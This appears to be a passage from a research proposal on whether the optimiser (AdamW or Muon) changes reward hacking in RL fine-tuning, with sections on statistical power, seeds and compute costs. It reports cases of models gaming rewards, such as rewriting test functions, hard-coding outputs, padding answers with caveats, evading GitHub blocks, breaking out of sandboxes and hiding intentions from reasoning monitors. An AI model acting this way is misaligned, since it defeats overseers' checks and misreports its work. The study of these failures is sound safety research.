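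Later work supports only half of this pattern. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, ran about 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of up to 600 million parameters. Models pretrained with AdamW consistently did better when also fine-tuned with AdamW. For models pretrained with Muon, neither optimiser was consistently better.

Both papers studied supervised fine-tuning, so neither shows how a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers affects reward hacking. A mismatch could still distort an experiment, because most open models were pretrained with Adam-type optimisers, which may put Muon at a disadvantage. If Muon damaged a policy's existing abilities while its proxy reward rose, true reward could fall, and this could look like a difference in how the optimisers exploit the reward. The same problem could affect reward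 models.

An experimenter could repeat the comparison on a model pretrained with Muon. If Muon led to more hacking only when training started from the AdamW-pretrained model, the mismatch between pretraining and RLHF optimisers would be a likely cause. But published models differ in many other ways, so a matched pair of small models like Qu and colleagues' would give a cleaner test.

### Reward scale

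Reward models trained with different optimisers may give scores with different spreads even when they rank responses identically. The Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as the scores within correctly ranked pairs move further apart, so an optimiser that lowers the loss faster can produce a wider spread by the end of training.

Let $g_r$ be the gradient that raises the reward and $g_{\mathrm{KL}}$ the gradient that raises the KL divergence. If every score doubles, the policy follows

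$$2g_r - \beta g_{\mathrm{KL}} = 2\left(g_r - \frac{\beta}{2}\, g_{\mathrm{KL}}\right)$$

For SGD, doubling the reward scores has the same effect as halving the KL weight and doubling the learning rate. AdamW and Muon mostly cancel changes in the overall scale of the gradient, so for them doubling the scores is close to halving the KL weight alone.

AdamW does not cancel the scale perfectly because of $\epsilon$. If the typical gradient for a weight is $10^{-7}$ and $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, halving every score shrinks that weight's step by about 8%. With larger gradients the effect is negligible.

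The spread of scores among the responses a policy is likely to write also affects how quickly it learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call the square of this spread the reward variance. They proved that, for gradient training with very small steps, the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{reward variance})^{-1/3}$$

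Halving every score divides the variance by 4, which raises this minimum time by a factor of about 1.6. The result holds however accurate the reward model is.

Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8B Pythia policy, after putting the reward models on a common scale. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave likely responses very similar scores. True reward rose more slowly with this model than with reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. Across the reward models, reward variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in proxy reward after one pass through the data, and at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. In longer runs with an imperfect reward model, true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of hacking.

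Differences in the spread of reward scores could easily mislead a comparison of reward-model optimisers. If a reward model trained with Muon gave scores that varied less, the policy might learn more slowly and start hacking later, even if the reward model's errors were just as easy to exploit. To correct for this, the experimenter should score the same starting-policy responses with every reward model, measure the spread of scores within each prompt, and divide each model's scores by its average spread.

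Rescaling by one number does not remove every difference between reward models, because one may separate responses well on coding prompts and poorly on advice, while another does the reverse. GRPO removes this variation by dividing by the spread within each group, but the division can magnify meaningless differences. Four responses with scores of 1, 1, 1.02 and 1.02 receive the same advantages as four with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 3.

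Developers who would use a reward model's scores without rescaling should also test them that way, because any change in their spread is then part of the practical effect of switching optimisers.

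## Seeds, sample size and cost

Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with very different amounts of reward hacking. The seed affects which responses a policy samples, so one policy may find an exploit and start earning reward for it earlier than another. An experimenter needs to know how much hacking varies when only the seed changes before attributing a difference to the optimiser.

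### Ten runs of one recipe

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B Qwen3.5 policy ten times with ordinary GRPO, changing only the seed. The policy wrote short Python programs and was rewarded for passing one test shown in the prompt. The remaining tests were hidden, and passing all of them served as the true reward. After 120 steps, each policy attempted 60 new problems.

| Outcome | Runs | Passed the visible test | Passed every test |
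|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 7 | 90–100% | 1.7% |
| Collapsed | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 1 | 8.3% | 0% |

Jiang and colleagues label a run as hacking if the two pass rates differ by more than 30 percentage points, and as collapsed if it passes the visible test on under 5% of problems. Collapsed runs need a separate category because three of the ten runs solved no problems but would count as honest if judged by the gap alone.

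*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes three seeds as the number researchers commonly report. With so few, one optimiser can look much safer than another by luck. If every run has a 70% chance of hacking whichever optimiser trains it, and an experimenter trains three policies with each of two optimisers, the number of hacking runs will differ by at least two about one time in six.

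Wolf and colleagues used eight seeds for nearly all their methods. They repeated the whole RLHF process for several rounds, and one method started each round from a blend of earlier policies. Its average true reward improved from round to round, but the seeds that had over-optimised most strongly did not recover, which a plot of the average alone would not have shown.

Ordinary performance varies far less. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write code with three seeds per setting, and the standard deviation of accuracy was under half a point for 32B models and up to about one point for 7B models. *QLPO* (2026) found more variation in response length, which the reward doesn't target, than in accuracy. Across three GRPO runs of a 7B model, accuracy averaged 68.7% with a standard deviation of 0.5, while response length averaged 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076.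 Neither paper measured hacking, but the contrast suggests that a seed count chosen for accuracy experiments will be too low for a hacking experiment.

### When hacking begins

The 325 AdamW runs in *SimHack* show how much the timing of hacking can vary. Deng and colleagues trained policies of 0.6B and 4B parameters with 33 recipes, using about 9,000 hours on A100 GPUs. In most runs, the prompt mentioned that a function called *run_tests()* would check the program but did not include the function's code. The policy could earn full reward by writing its own version of that function. In 20 of the runs, the reward depended only on the examples printed in the prompt, so the policy could hard-code the expected outputs.

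Sampling more responses per prompt could make hacking onset, the point at which half the responses hack, come earlier, probably because a larger sample is more likely to contain a rare exploit. Putting easy problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders. Four problem orders that Deng and colleagues designed to delay hacking had onsets 96.6% later, on average, than four simpler orders. The learning rate also affected onset. The starting policy's hacking rate was a poor predictor of onset, since a policy that hacked more before training could take longer to reach it.

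Onset also varied a good deal between runs of the same recipe. Deng and colleagues trained eight of the 4B recipes ten times each. They randomly split each set of ten runs into two groups of five and used one group's median onset to predict the other's. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the most erratic recipe.

They do not report a standard deviation for onset, but we can estimate it roughly from this error. If onsets are normally distributed, two medians of five runs each differ by 23.5% on average when the standard deviation is about 40% of the typical onset. Detecting a 25% delay would then take about 40 runs per optimiser, and detecting a 50% delay would take about 10. An effect as large as the one from the redesigned problem orders would show up in a handful of runs.

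Deng and colleagues mainly aimed to avoid such runs. Their simulator gives each problem a probability of a correct, hacking or other response, and learns from real runs how each batch shifts those probabilities across all the problems. After fitting it to ten runs of the 0.6B model, they predicted the median onset of hacking for the 4B recipes with an error of 11.3%, half the error of an estimate from five real runs. The simulator was fitted only to AdamW runs, so it can't be used as it is to compare optimisers. Someone could refit it to small-model runs with Muon and use it to choose promising conditions for larger models, though nobody appears to have tried this.

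### Reward models that differ only in their seeds

Reward models trained on the same comparisons also differ by chance, in ways that barely show in test accuracy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed this early on in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times with new seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. Within each set of 25, the standard deviation of test accuracy was only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points.

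The reward models disagreed much more about responses that one of them had selected. The table covers the largest size, 3B parameters, on summaries of Reddit posts. One reward model selected the best of $n$ summaries, and the others then scored that summary.

| n | Score from the model that chose | Scores from models with the same pretraining seed | Scores from models with other pretraining seeds |
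|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

When a reward model selected the best of $n = 64$ summaries, the gain in score was only about three-quarters as large under reward models with other pretraining seeds. Two reward models selected the same summary on 43% of prompts if they shared a pretraining seed and on 26% if they did not. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies by RL, the rankings from different reward models diverged further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

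The seed can also affect whether a particular hack appears. In one dialogue task, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists. Policies trained with three of five reward models that differed in their pretraining seeds wrote lists in roughly half their answers.

Newer reward models show a similar pattern. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trained reward models with five seeds and scored them on RewardBench 2, a standard test of difficult comparisons. The overall score varied by about 0.011 across seeds, but the score on one subset that depends on subtle differences between responses varied by 0.072. If an optimiser changed that subset's score by 0.05, training one reward model per optimiser would not be enough to distinguish the change from seed variation.

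### The reward model as the unit of replication

To test the reward model's optimiser, an experimenter has to repeat the reward model's training. Suppose they train one reward model with AdamW and one with Muon, then train 20 policies against each. The 40 policies give a precise comparison of those two reward models but little evidence about the two optimisers, because another AdamW reward model might have been much easier or harder to exploit.

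If there are $m$ reward models per optimiser and $k$ policy runs against each, the standard error of an optimiser's average hacking rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}^2}{mk}}$$

where $\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the standard deviation between reward models and $\sigma_{\mathrm{run}}$ the standard deviation between policy runs that share a reward model. More policy runs shrink only the second term. The table uses invented values of 0.12 and 0.09, and every row has 20 policy runs.

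| Reward models | Policy runs against each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.122 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.034 |

The design in the top row also gives no way to estimate $\sigma_{\mathrm{RM}}$, because it uses only one reward model. An analyst who treated the 20 runs as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.020. If they compared two optimisers that way, they would find a "significant" difference about 75% of the time even if the optimisers had identical effects.

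With these values, a second policy run per reward model makes sense only if training a reward model costs more than about 3.6 times as much as training a policy. The ratio is usually lower, so one run per reward model is the better default. In best-of-n, which needs no policy training, each reward model also gives only one observation, however many prompts and responses it scores. Khalaf and colleagues were therefore right to repeat the reward model training, but their four reward models per setting are too few to detect a modest effect.

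Varying only the fine-tuning seed misses some of the chance variation. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining seeds matter more than fine-tuning seeds, so if every reward model starts from the same pretrained model, the result may apply only to that model. They released all 15 of their pretrained T5 models, and an experimenter could use each optimiser to train reward models from every one of them. But T5 is an old design, and repeating the experiment on two or three current models might be more useful to developers.

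### How many runs

Power is the chance that an experiment detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of runs needed with each optimiser is roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ the difference to detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same formula to RL on language models, using a measured standard deviation of 0.05. A 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds per setting, and a 2-point gain takes about 99.

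Hacking rates are likely to vary more. In the invented example above, the two sources of variation combine to $\sqrt{0.12^2 + 0.09^2} = 0.15$. Each run in this table has its own reward model.

| Standard deviation between runs | Runs per optimiser for a 10-point difference | Runs per optimiser for a 20-point difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 36 | 9 |
| 0.30 | 142 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 318 | 80 |

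The smallest entries are slightly too low, because a t-test on so few runs needs one or two more. The bottom row matches the ten runs by Jiang and colleagues, in which the gap between visible and full pass rates had a standard deviation of 0.45. When nearly every run either hacks completely or not at all, measuring the average hacking rate takes many runs. A test bed where AdamW policies usually hack on 30% to 60% of responses should need far fewer.

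With a standard deviation of 15 points and three runs per optimiser, a difference between optimisers must be at least 34 points to have an 80% chance of being detected, and larger still if a t-test is used. With 36 runs per optimiser, the 95% interval around the estimated difference is about ±7 points, so even an estimate of zero would be consistent with a 5-point effect.

The standard deviation has to come from separate training runs, not from fluctuations between the checkpoints of one run or the uncertainty from testing a policy on a limited number of problems. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one recipe repeatedly with new seeds and found that variation between runs was about twice the benchmark's sampling error. It measured ordinary performance, but a hacking experiment should include the same check. Testing each policy on 1,000 problems instead of 60 takes little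 compute and is worth doing, but it can't make up for too few training runs.

A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If ten pilot runs give 0.15, the true value could plausibly be from 0.10 to 0.27, so the experiment would need between 17 and 118 runs per optimiser. It is safer to plan for a value above the pilot's estimate, or to set a rule in advance for adding runs if the variation is larger than expected.

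### Sharing reward models and seeds

Testing the policy's optimiser can take far fewer runs if both optimisers are tested on the same reward models. For each reward model, the experimenter trains one policy with AdamW and one with Muon. How easy the reward model is to exploit affects both policies, so it cancels out of the comparison and leaves only the between-run variation of 0.09. Detecting a 10-point difference then takes 13 reward models and 26 policy runs, instead of 72 runs with separate reward models. More than one reward model is still necessary because the optimiser's effect might depend on the reward model's particular errors.

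Sharing also makes the crossed design feasible. Suppose the experimenter trains 18 reward models with each optimiser and two policies against each reward model, for 72 policy runs in total. With the same standard deviations, this design could detect the following effects.

| Effect | Standard error | Smallest difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's optimiser | 0.021 | 6 points |
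| Reward model's optimiser | 0.045 | 13 points |
| Interaction between the two | 0.042 | 12 points |

These figures assume that switching the policy's optimiser has the same effect with every reward model of a given kind. If it doesn't, the policy and interaction rows are too optimistic.

The two policies in a pair should also share a seed. *WinDOM* (2026) reports training a model three times with GRPO to locate items on a screen. The seed controlled which 8,000 prompts each run used, their order, and the random numbers used to sample each response, while the starting weights were identical in all three runs. Giving an AdamW run and a Muon run the same seed therefore gives them the same prompts in the same order. The benefit may be small, because after the first update the two policies assign different probabilities to each word, and the same random numbers begin to produce different responses.

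If the final hacking rates of paired runs have a correlation of $\rho$, pairing reduces the required number of runs by a fraction $\rho$. A correlation of 0.3 would cut 36 runs per optimiser to about 25. A pilot can estimate $\rho$, and sharing seeds requires no extra compute even if $\rho$ is zero.

### What the runs cost

Deng and colleagues' runs used about 13 GPU-hours each for the 0.6B model and 49 for the 4B model, with an average of about 28 across all 325 runs. A reasonable tuning budget for two optimisers is 50 runs, enough to test five learning rates per optimiser with five seeds each. The table adds these to the main runs needed if the standard deviation is 0.15. Its last row allows for 75 tuning runs and a stricter test, for reasons given below.

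| Experiment | Main runs | Tuning runs | A100 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two optimisers, 20-point difference | 18 | 50 | 1,900 |
| Two optimisers, 10-point difference | 72 | 50 | 3,400 |
| Three optimisers, 10-point difference | 144 | 75 | 6,100 |

The middle experiment would take about five weeks on one machine with four A100s. It would take about 1,600 GPU-hours with only the small model, or about 6,000 with only the 4B model. Because tuning takes up most of the smallest experiment, aiming to detect a 10-point difference instead of a 20-point one takes less than twice as many GPU-hours in total.

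These costs are for a task where a program computes the reward. Using learned reward models would add the cost of training them and scoring every response. Deng and colleagues capped responses at 1,536 tokens, and longer responses would also raise the cost.

### Runs that never reach onset

Some policies will finish training without reaching hacking onset. For such runs, Deng and colleagues recorded the last training step as the onset. This is convenient for scoring predictions, but it can distort a comparison of optimisers. For one recipe, with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ instead of the usual $7 \times 10^{-5}$, both the simulator and the five real runs had an error of exactly zero, probably because most runs never reached onset and so the medians being compared were all the last step.

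In an invented example, each optimiser has five runs of 200 training steps. With optimiser A, hacking begins at steps 60, 80 and 100 in three runs and does not begin in the other two. With B, it begins at steps 120 and 150 in two runs and does not begin in the other three. Counting the missing onsets as step 200 gives average onsets of 128 and 174, a difference of 46 steps. If training had continued to step 400 with no further onsets, the same method would give 208 and 294, a difference of 86, so the measured delay depends on when the experimenter stopped training.

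Medical researchers face the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a trial, and their methods carry over. A Kaplan-Meier curve shows the share of runs that have not yet reached onset at each step, and a log-rank test compares two such curves without inventing onsets for the unfinished runs. Power then depends on the number of onsets more than the number of runs. If one optimiser's runs reach onset at $h$ times the rate of the other's, the total number of onsets needed is about

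$$\frac{4\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{(\ln h)^2}$$

To detect an optimiser effect that halves the rate of reward hacking onset, an experiment needs about 65 onsets across both groups. If 70% of runs reach onset, that means about 93 runs in total.

The experimenter should treat a collapsed run differently from one that is still working at the last step, because the collapsed run can no longer start hacking. They should also report how many runs collapsed for each optimiser alongside the onset curves.

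### Fixing the analysis in advance

An experiment that compares several optimisers on several measures can find a difference by chance. Comparing three optimisers in pairs on four measures (such as final hacking rate, onset of hacking, true reward at equal KL, and true reward at equal proxy reward) takes 12 tests. If optimiser choice had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level.

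The simplest protection against false alarms is to name one main measure before the main runs begin and treat the rest as exploratory. Comparing three optimisers still involves three pairwise tests, so the 5% false-alarm rate has to be divided by three. This raises the number of runs needed to detect a 10-point difference from 36 to 48 per optimiser, which gives the 144 runs in the cost table.

Publishing the plan beforehand lets readers check that the experimenter kept to it. Besides the main measure, the plan should state how the learning rates will be chosen, at which KL or proxy reward the policies will be compared, what counts as a hack or a collapse, and how small a difference would be too small to matter. It should also fix the number of runs. An experimenter who tests for a difference after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, raises the false-alarm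 rate from 5% to about 14%. Some methods allow early checks without raising the false-alarm rate, but the experimenter has to choose one before looking at the results.

Pilot runs can inform all these choices but, like tuning runs, they should stay out of the final analysis.

### A positive control

If the optimisers tie, a positive control can show whether the experiment could have detected a difference. The control is a change already known to affect hacking. The KL weight is a good candidate, and Eisenstein and colleagues showed how strong its effect can be. They trained policies on the dialogue task with several KL weights and scored the results with a much larger reward model.

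| KL weight | Score with 220M-parameter reward models | Score with 3B reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 2.02 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 2.32 |

Halving the KL weight from 0.05 to 0.025 eliminated the policy's gains with the small reward models but raised the score with the large ones. The control therefore works only where the proxy is weak enough, which a pilot should confirm on the chosen test bed. The rising scores in the last column are also somewhat doubtful, because the judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data, detected more hacking than the original judge.

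On a coding task like Deng and colleagues', the control could sample 64 responses per prompt instead of 16, which is expected to make hacking start earlier. It needs only one extra group because the AdamW runs from the main experiment can also serve as its baseline. Nine extra runs against 36 baseline runs are more than enough to detect a 20-point effect on the hacking rate, and at 28 GPU-hours each they would take about 250 GPU-hours.

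A control with a moderate effect tests an experiment's sensitivity better than one with an enormous effect, because an experiment could easily detect a collapse like the one from 1.03 to −0.35 and still miss a 10-point difference between optimisers. The experimenter should use the pilot to find a change in KL weight that shifts hacking by about as much as the smallest optimiser effect worth detecting, then use that change as the control, with as many runs as each optimiser gets.

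## Whether the question deserves research effort

A first comparison of optimisers would need only modest compute, but it would take time that researchers could spend on methods that already reduce reward hacking. The case for running it is that an optimiser is easy to change, experiments on reward hacking rarely change it, and a large effect would alter how researchers interpret earlier results.

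### A setting that most hacking experiments leave alone

Switching optimisers requires no new preference data, reward model or repairs to the training tasks. It may take a few lines of configuration in a small experiment, but it takes more work in a large one because Muon needs the whole gradient matrix, and the usual software for large-scale training splits each matrix across processors. Qu and colleagues avoided such software in their Muon runs for this reason.

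*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models pretrained with Muon, after nearly a decade in which AdamW had no serious rival. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's models, describes a large RL run that used a Muon variant called Muown. Some developers are therefore already choosing between these optimisers for RL without evidence about how the choice affects reward hacking.

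Research on reward hacking has relied almost entirely on Adam and AdamW. If another optimiser led to much more or much less hacking, the published results might hold only for the optimiser that produced them. For example, a developer who trains with Muon can't tell whether the redesigned problem orders in *SimHack* would delay hacking as much as they did under AdamW.

The choice between standard optimisers can also affect flatness, which the work on gradient regularisation links to hacking. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared AdamW and Muon on several datasets and found that the average curvature of the loss at each optimiser's best checkpoint was 1.2 to 2.8 times lower with Muon on every dataset. But these models learned to imitate written answers, so it remains unknown whether the difference appears in RL or is large enough to affect hacking.

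### Choosing an optimiser for the solutions it finds

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed. A neural network's loss has many low points, and the optimiser helps determine which one training reaches. Speed would be all that mattered if there were only one low point, because every working optimiser would end up there. Pascanu and colleagues conclude that researchers should design optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties, even if that makes training slower.

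In one example, they trained a small network on three scrambled versions of the MNIST digits in turn, using SGD, AdamW or Shampoo. Shampoo accounts for how the gradients of different weights vary together, whereas AdamW rescales each weight's update separately. Without their running averages, Shampoo and Muon take the same step. Each optimiser was tuned separately, and all three started from the same weights in each of ten repeats. The Shampoo networks finished with the highest average accuracy across the three tasks because they forgot less of the earlier ones. In another test, they trained a network on two digits at a time. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help, which counts against step size as the explanation.

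Their other example is an optimiser that favours sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's update by the weight's own size raised to some power:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,|\theta_t|^{\beta}\, g_t$$

With $\beta = 1$, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. So small weights tend to stay small, and a developer can delete many of them with little loss of accuracy. But training is slower and harder to tune.

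Pascanu and colleagues present these examples as closer to thought experiments than proof, and neither example involves a reward. The difference in forgetting may not carry over to language models. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* measured how much models forgot during RL on mathematics problems and found no clear difference between AdamW and Muon.

One argument for building a preference into the optimiser rather than the model is that developers who start from a pretrained model can't change its architecture but can still choose how to fine-tune it. For reward hacking, the more relevant alternative is a penalty such as gradient regularisation. A standard optimiser that gave the same protection would need less compute because it would not need the second gradient, but nobody has found one.

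A weaker argument comes from informal remarks that Kimi models, which Moonshot AI trains with Muon, respond differently from models trained with AdamW alone. Moonshot AI also puts a lot of effort into curating its training data, which could easily explain a distinctive style. GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 used Muon too, so Muon can't by itself explain anything peculiar to Kimi. A fair comparison needs models that differ only in their optimiser, like the 1.2B models pretrained for *The Ephemeral Cost*, and even then a difference in style would not establish a difference in reward hacking.

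### Doubts about a useful answer

The evidence on reward models suggests that no optimiser will be safest in every setting. In the MNIST experiments, SGD did better than Muon when the misleading cue was faint and worse when it was bright. An experimenter might find that Muon reduces length bias on one preference dataset and increases it on another, and would then have no general advice to give developers.

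Such a result could still be useful if the strength of the cue predicted which optimiser did better, though establishing this would take a much larger budget than one comparison. A large effect in either direction would also limit how far published results apply.

Switching optimisers might also make the policy worse at its task. Muon collapsed in GRPO experiments by Fan and colleagues, and Qu and colleagues found that fully fine-tuning Llama 2-7B with Muon lowered accuracy on GSM8K. *The Ephemeral Cost* provides the best evidence against this concern. Its RL experiments tuned each optimiser's learning rate separately and used three seeds. On Qwen3-1.7B, AdamW reached 77.8% on a standard mathematics test and Muon 78.2%. On a harder test they reached 40.6% and 43.1%, a gap within the variation between seeds. In the paper's experiments fine-tuning Llama 2-7B on a broad mix of instructions,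 Muon had the higher average over six benchmarks, 41.2 against 38.2.

Given these results, a loss of performance can be avoided, but only by tuning each stage separately. In *The Ephemeral Cost*, Muon's best learning rates in RL were two to four times AdamW's. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Muon's best rate was about a third of AdamW's.

Results from small models may not hold at scale. Li and colleagues found that the fine-tuning gap between Muon and AdamW can reverse as pretraining data increases. In *The Ephemeral Cost*, a 1.2B model pretrained with AdamW on 24 billion tokens averaged 17.2 when fine-tuned with Muon and 15.8 with AdamW. After 193 billion tokens of pretraining, the averages were 21.9 with Muon and 22.0 with AdamW.

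Small runs have predicted hacking in larger ones. Deng and colleagues used their simulator to rank eight recipes for a 4B model by how soon hacking would begin, and the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual one. A 4B model is far smaller than the leading models, but most published hacking experiments also use small models, so a small-scale result would be enough to show whether those experiments' findings depend on the optimiser.

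### What laboratories have done about hacking

The most serious competition for research effort comes from other ways of reducing hacking. Laboratories published unusually detailed accounts of these in 2026.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mild case involving a reward for style. OpenAI had rewarded playful language when training ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, that reward tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same problem. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, and the habit spread to responses without that setting. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and showed the same habit.

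According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview in February. The model had begun addressing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding many caveats to earn a reward for honesty. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged over 10% of the environments for faults such as hackable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated them only once they were fixed.

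Anthropic also deliberately trained a model on 80 hackable environments. In simulated tests, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems more than Anthropic's public models did. A method that reliably delayed reward hacking could therefore help prevent such behaviour as well as wasted training.

Much of the work on coding tasks is closing loopholes. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments during a single run. One public set of tasks had exposed the correct solution in the project's version history. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing each submitted patch in a separate environment, so that the policy can't tamper with the checks, and giving zero reward to any solution that a judging model classifies as a successful hack.

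*MiMo-V2.6* combines several of these methods. In one example, a policy asked to fix a bug in a Python package installed a newer release and looked up the fix there. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions, cut off network access and trained the model on corrected examples of its own hacking. Xiaomi then had a separate agent attack the environments, repaired the flaws it found, and repeated this until the agent found no more. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final run, although this figure excludes undetected hacks. The run used Muown, but there was no matching AdamW run, so it provides no evidence about the optimiser's effect on hacking.

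None of the remedies that OpenAI, Anthropic or Xiaomi describe involves changing the optimiser. The table lists the optimiser alongside other changes with measured effects. The figures come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Change | Measured effect | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Closing loopholes | Exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8% | Finished models using tools |
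| Removing cheating examples before RL | Hacking rate fell from 96.3% to near zero | One 7B policy in Countdown-Code |
| Reordering training problems | Hacking onset came 96.6% later | Coding tasks in *SimHack* |
| Doubling a low KL weight | True reward rose from −0.35 to 1.03 | Dialogue, with small reward models |
| Gradient regularisation | Accuracy rose from 20.7% to 41.0% | 0.5B policy with a judging model |
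| Switching the optimiser | Not measured | None |

The top row comes from *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), in which task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Its models received no further training, so they could not learn to get around the new defences. Reordering the problems did not reduce performance either, since correct solutions before hacking onset rose by 4.7% in relative terms.

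An optimiser would have to perform well to be worth adding to the existing methods for reducing reward hacking. The best argument for testing optimisers is that most of the other methods depend on someone noticing the problem. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that when Qwen's developers blocked certain actions on GitHub, agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Adding a monitor of the policy's reasoning to the reward can teach the policy to hide its intentions while it continues to hack. Anthropic wrote in a later assessment of its security incidents that reducing hacking in RL gets harder as models advance. A better optimiser might reduce exploits that nobody has identified. However, gradient regularisation and a higher KL weight don't require anyone to identify the exploit either, and both already have evidence behind them.

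### What a small first study could decide

Whether to run a study depends on what people would do differently after seeing its result. A first study of the policy's optimiser could train a 0.6B model on coding tasks with a loophole, using AdamW in some runs and Muon in others. Each optimiser would need 15 tuning runs (five learning rates with three seeds each) and then ten main runs. Ten more AdamW runs with a redesigned problem order would serve as the positive control. If each run used as many GPU-hours as Deng and colleagues' small runs, the 60 runs would take about 800 GPU-hours, or just over a week on four A100s.

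Suppose a larger study follows only if the small one finds a difference. Let $p$ be the chance that the optimiser has a large effect, $V$ the value of confirming it, $C$ the cost of the larger study and $c$ the cost of the small one. If the small study has 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, and the larger one settles the matter, the expected gain is

$$0.8\,p\,(V - C) \;-\; 0.05\,(1-p)\,C \;-\; c$$

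With a guess of $p = 10\%$, $c = 800$ GPU-hours and $C = 6{,}000$, the two-step plan breaks even when $V$ is about 19,000 GPU-hours, compared with 60,000 for going straight to the larger study. If the chance of a large effect is 2%, the two-step plan's break-even value rises to about 74,000.

For comparison, Anthropic discarded three days of training, and 270 GPUs running for that long use about 19,000 GPU-hours. A large developer could recover the cost of the study by avoiding one such loss, if the result held at its scale. An academic group would gain mainly by learning whether earlier findings depend on AdamW, and it is harder to put a price on that knowledge. These comparisons leave out researchers' time, which may well cost more than the compute.

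The small study would justify a larger one if reward hacking began at least 50% earlier or later with Muon than with AdamW, and if the policies still differed in true reward at equal proxy reward. The larger study would test a second type of exploit and a larger model. If the gap disappeared at equal step sizes, it would make more sense to study learning rates instead.

The result would justify dropping the question if the control showed a clear delay and the optimisers did not differ. With ten runs each, the 95% interval would extend a little under 40% on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out a 50% change in onset but not a 25% one. Since reordering the problems can nearly double the time to onset, a 25% change would seldom be worth pursuing. If neither the control nor the optimiser comparison showed a difference, the study would be inconclusive.

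### A separate study or an extra group of runs

Researchers who are already planning an experiment on reward hacking could add Muon to it with less compute than a separate experiment would take. If the plan includes ten runs with a well-tuned AdamW recipe, adding Muon takes 15 tuning runs and ten main runs, about 330 GPU-hours on the same small model. The treatment the experiment was designed to test can also serve as the positive control. If AdamW would otherwise run at a default learning rate, it needs 15 tuning runs of its own for a fair comparison, which raises the total to about 530 GPU-hours.

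Adding a group also lets the experimenter test directly whether published results generalise, by applying the treatment under both optimisers. This takes another ten runs with Muon. If onset varies as much as in *SimHack*, ten runs in each of the four groups could probably show that a delay of 96.6% under AdamW had disappeared under Muon, but not that it had halved.

The disadvantage is that a test bed chosen for another purpose may produce too little or too much hacking to show a difference between the optimisers, or may train the policy with LoRA, as in all of Deng and colleagues' runs. Those researchers plan to release their data. If someone added ten Muon runs and used the existing AdamW runs as the baseline, the comparison would cover only training with LoRA, and any change in software since the original runs could be mistaken for an effect of the optimiser.

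There is little evidence that the policy's optimiser has a large effect on reward hacking, so adding Muon to a planned experiment that updates all the weights is a better first step than running a separate study. The reward model's optimiser is a better subject for a separate study, because few hacking experiments train enough reward models to compare optimisers. That study can use best-of-n on the public pool of responses that Khalaf and colleagues used.
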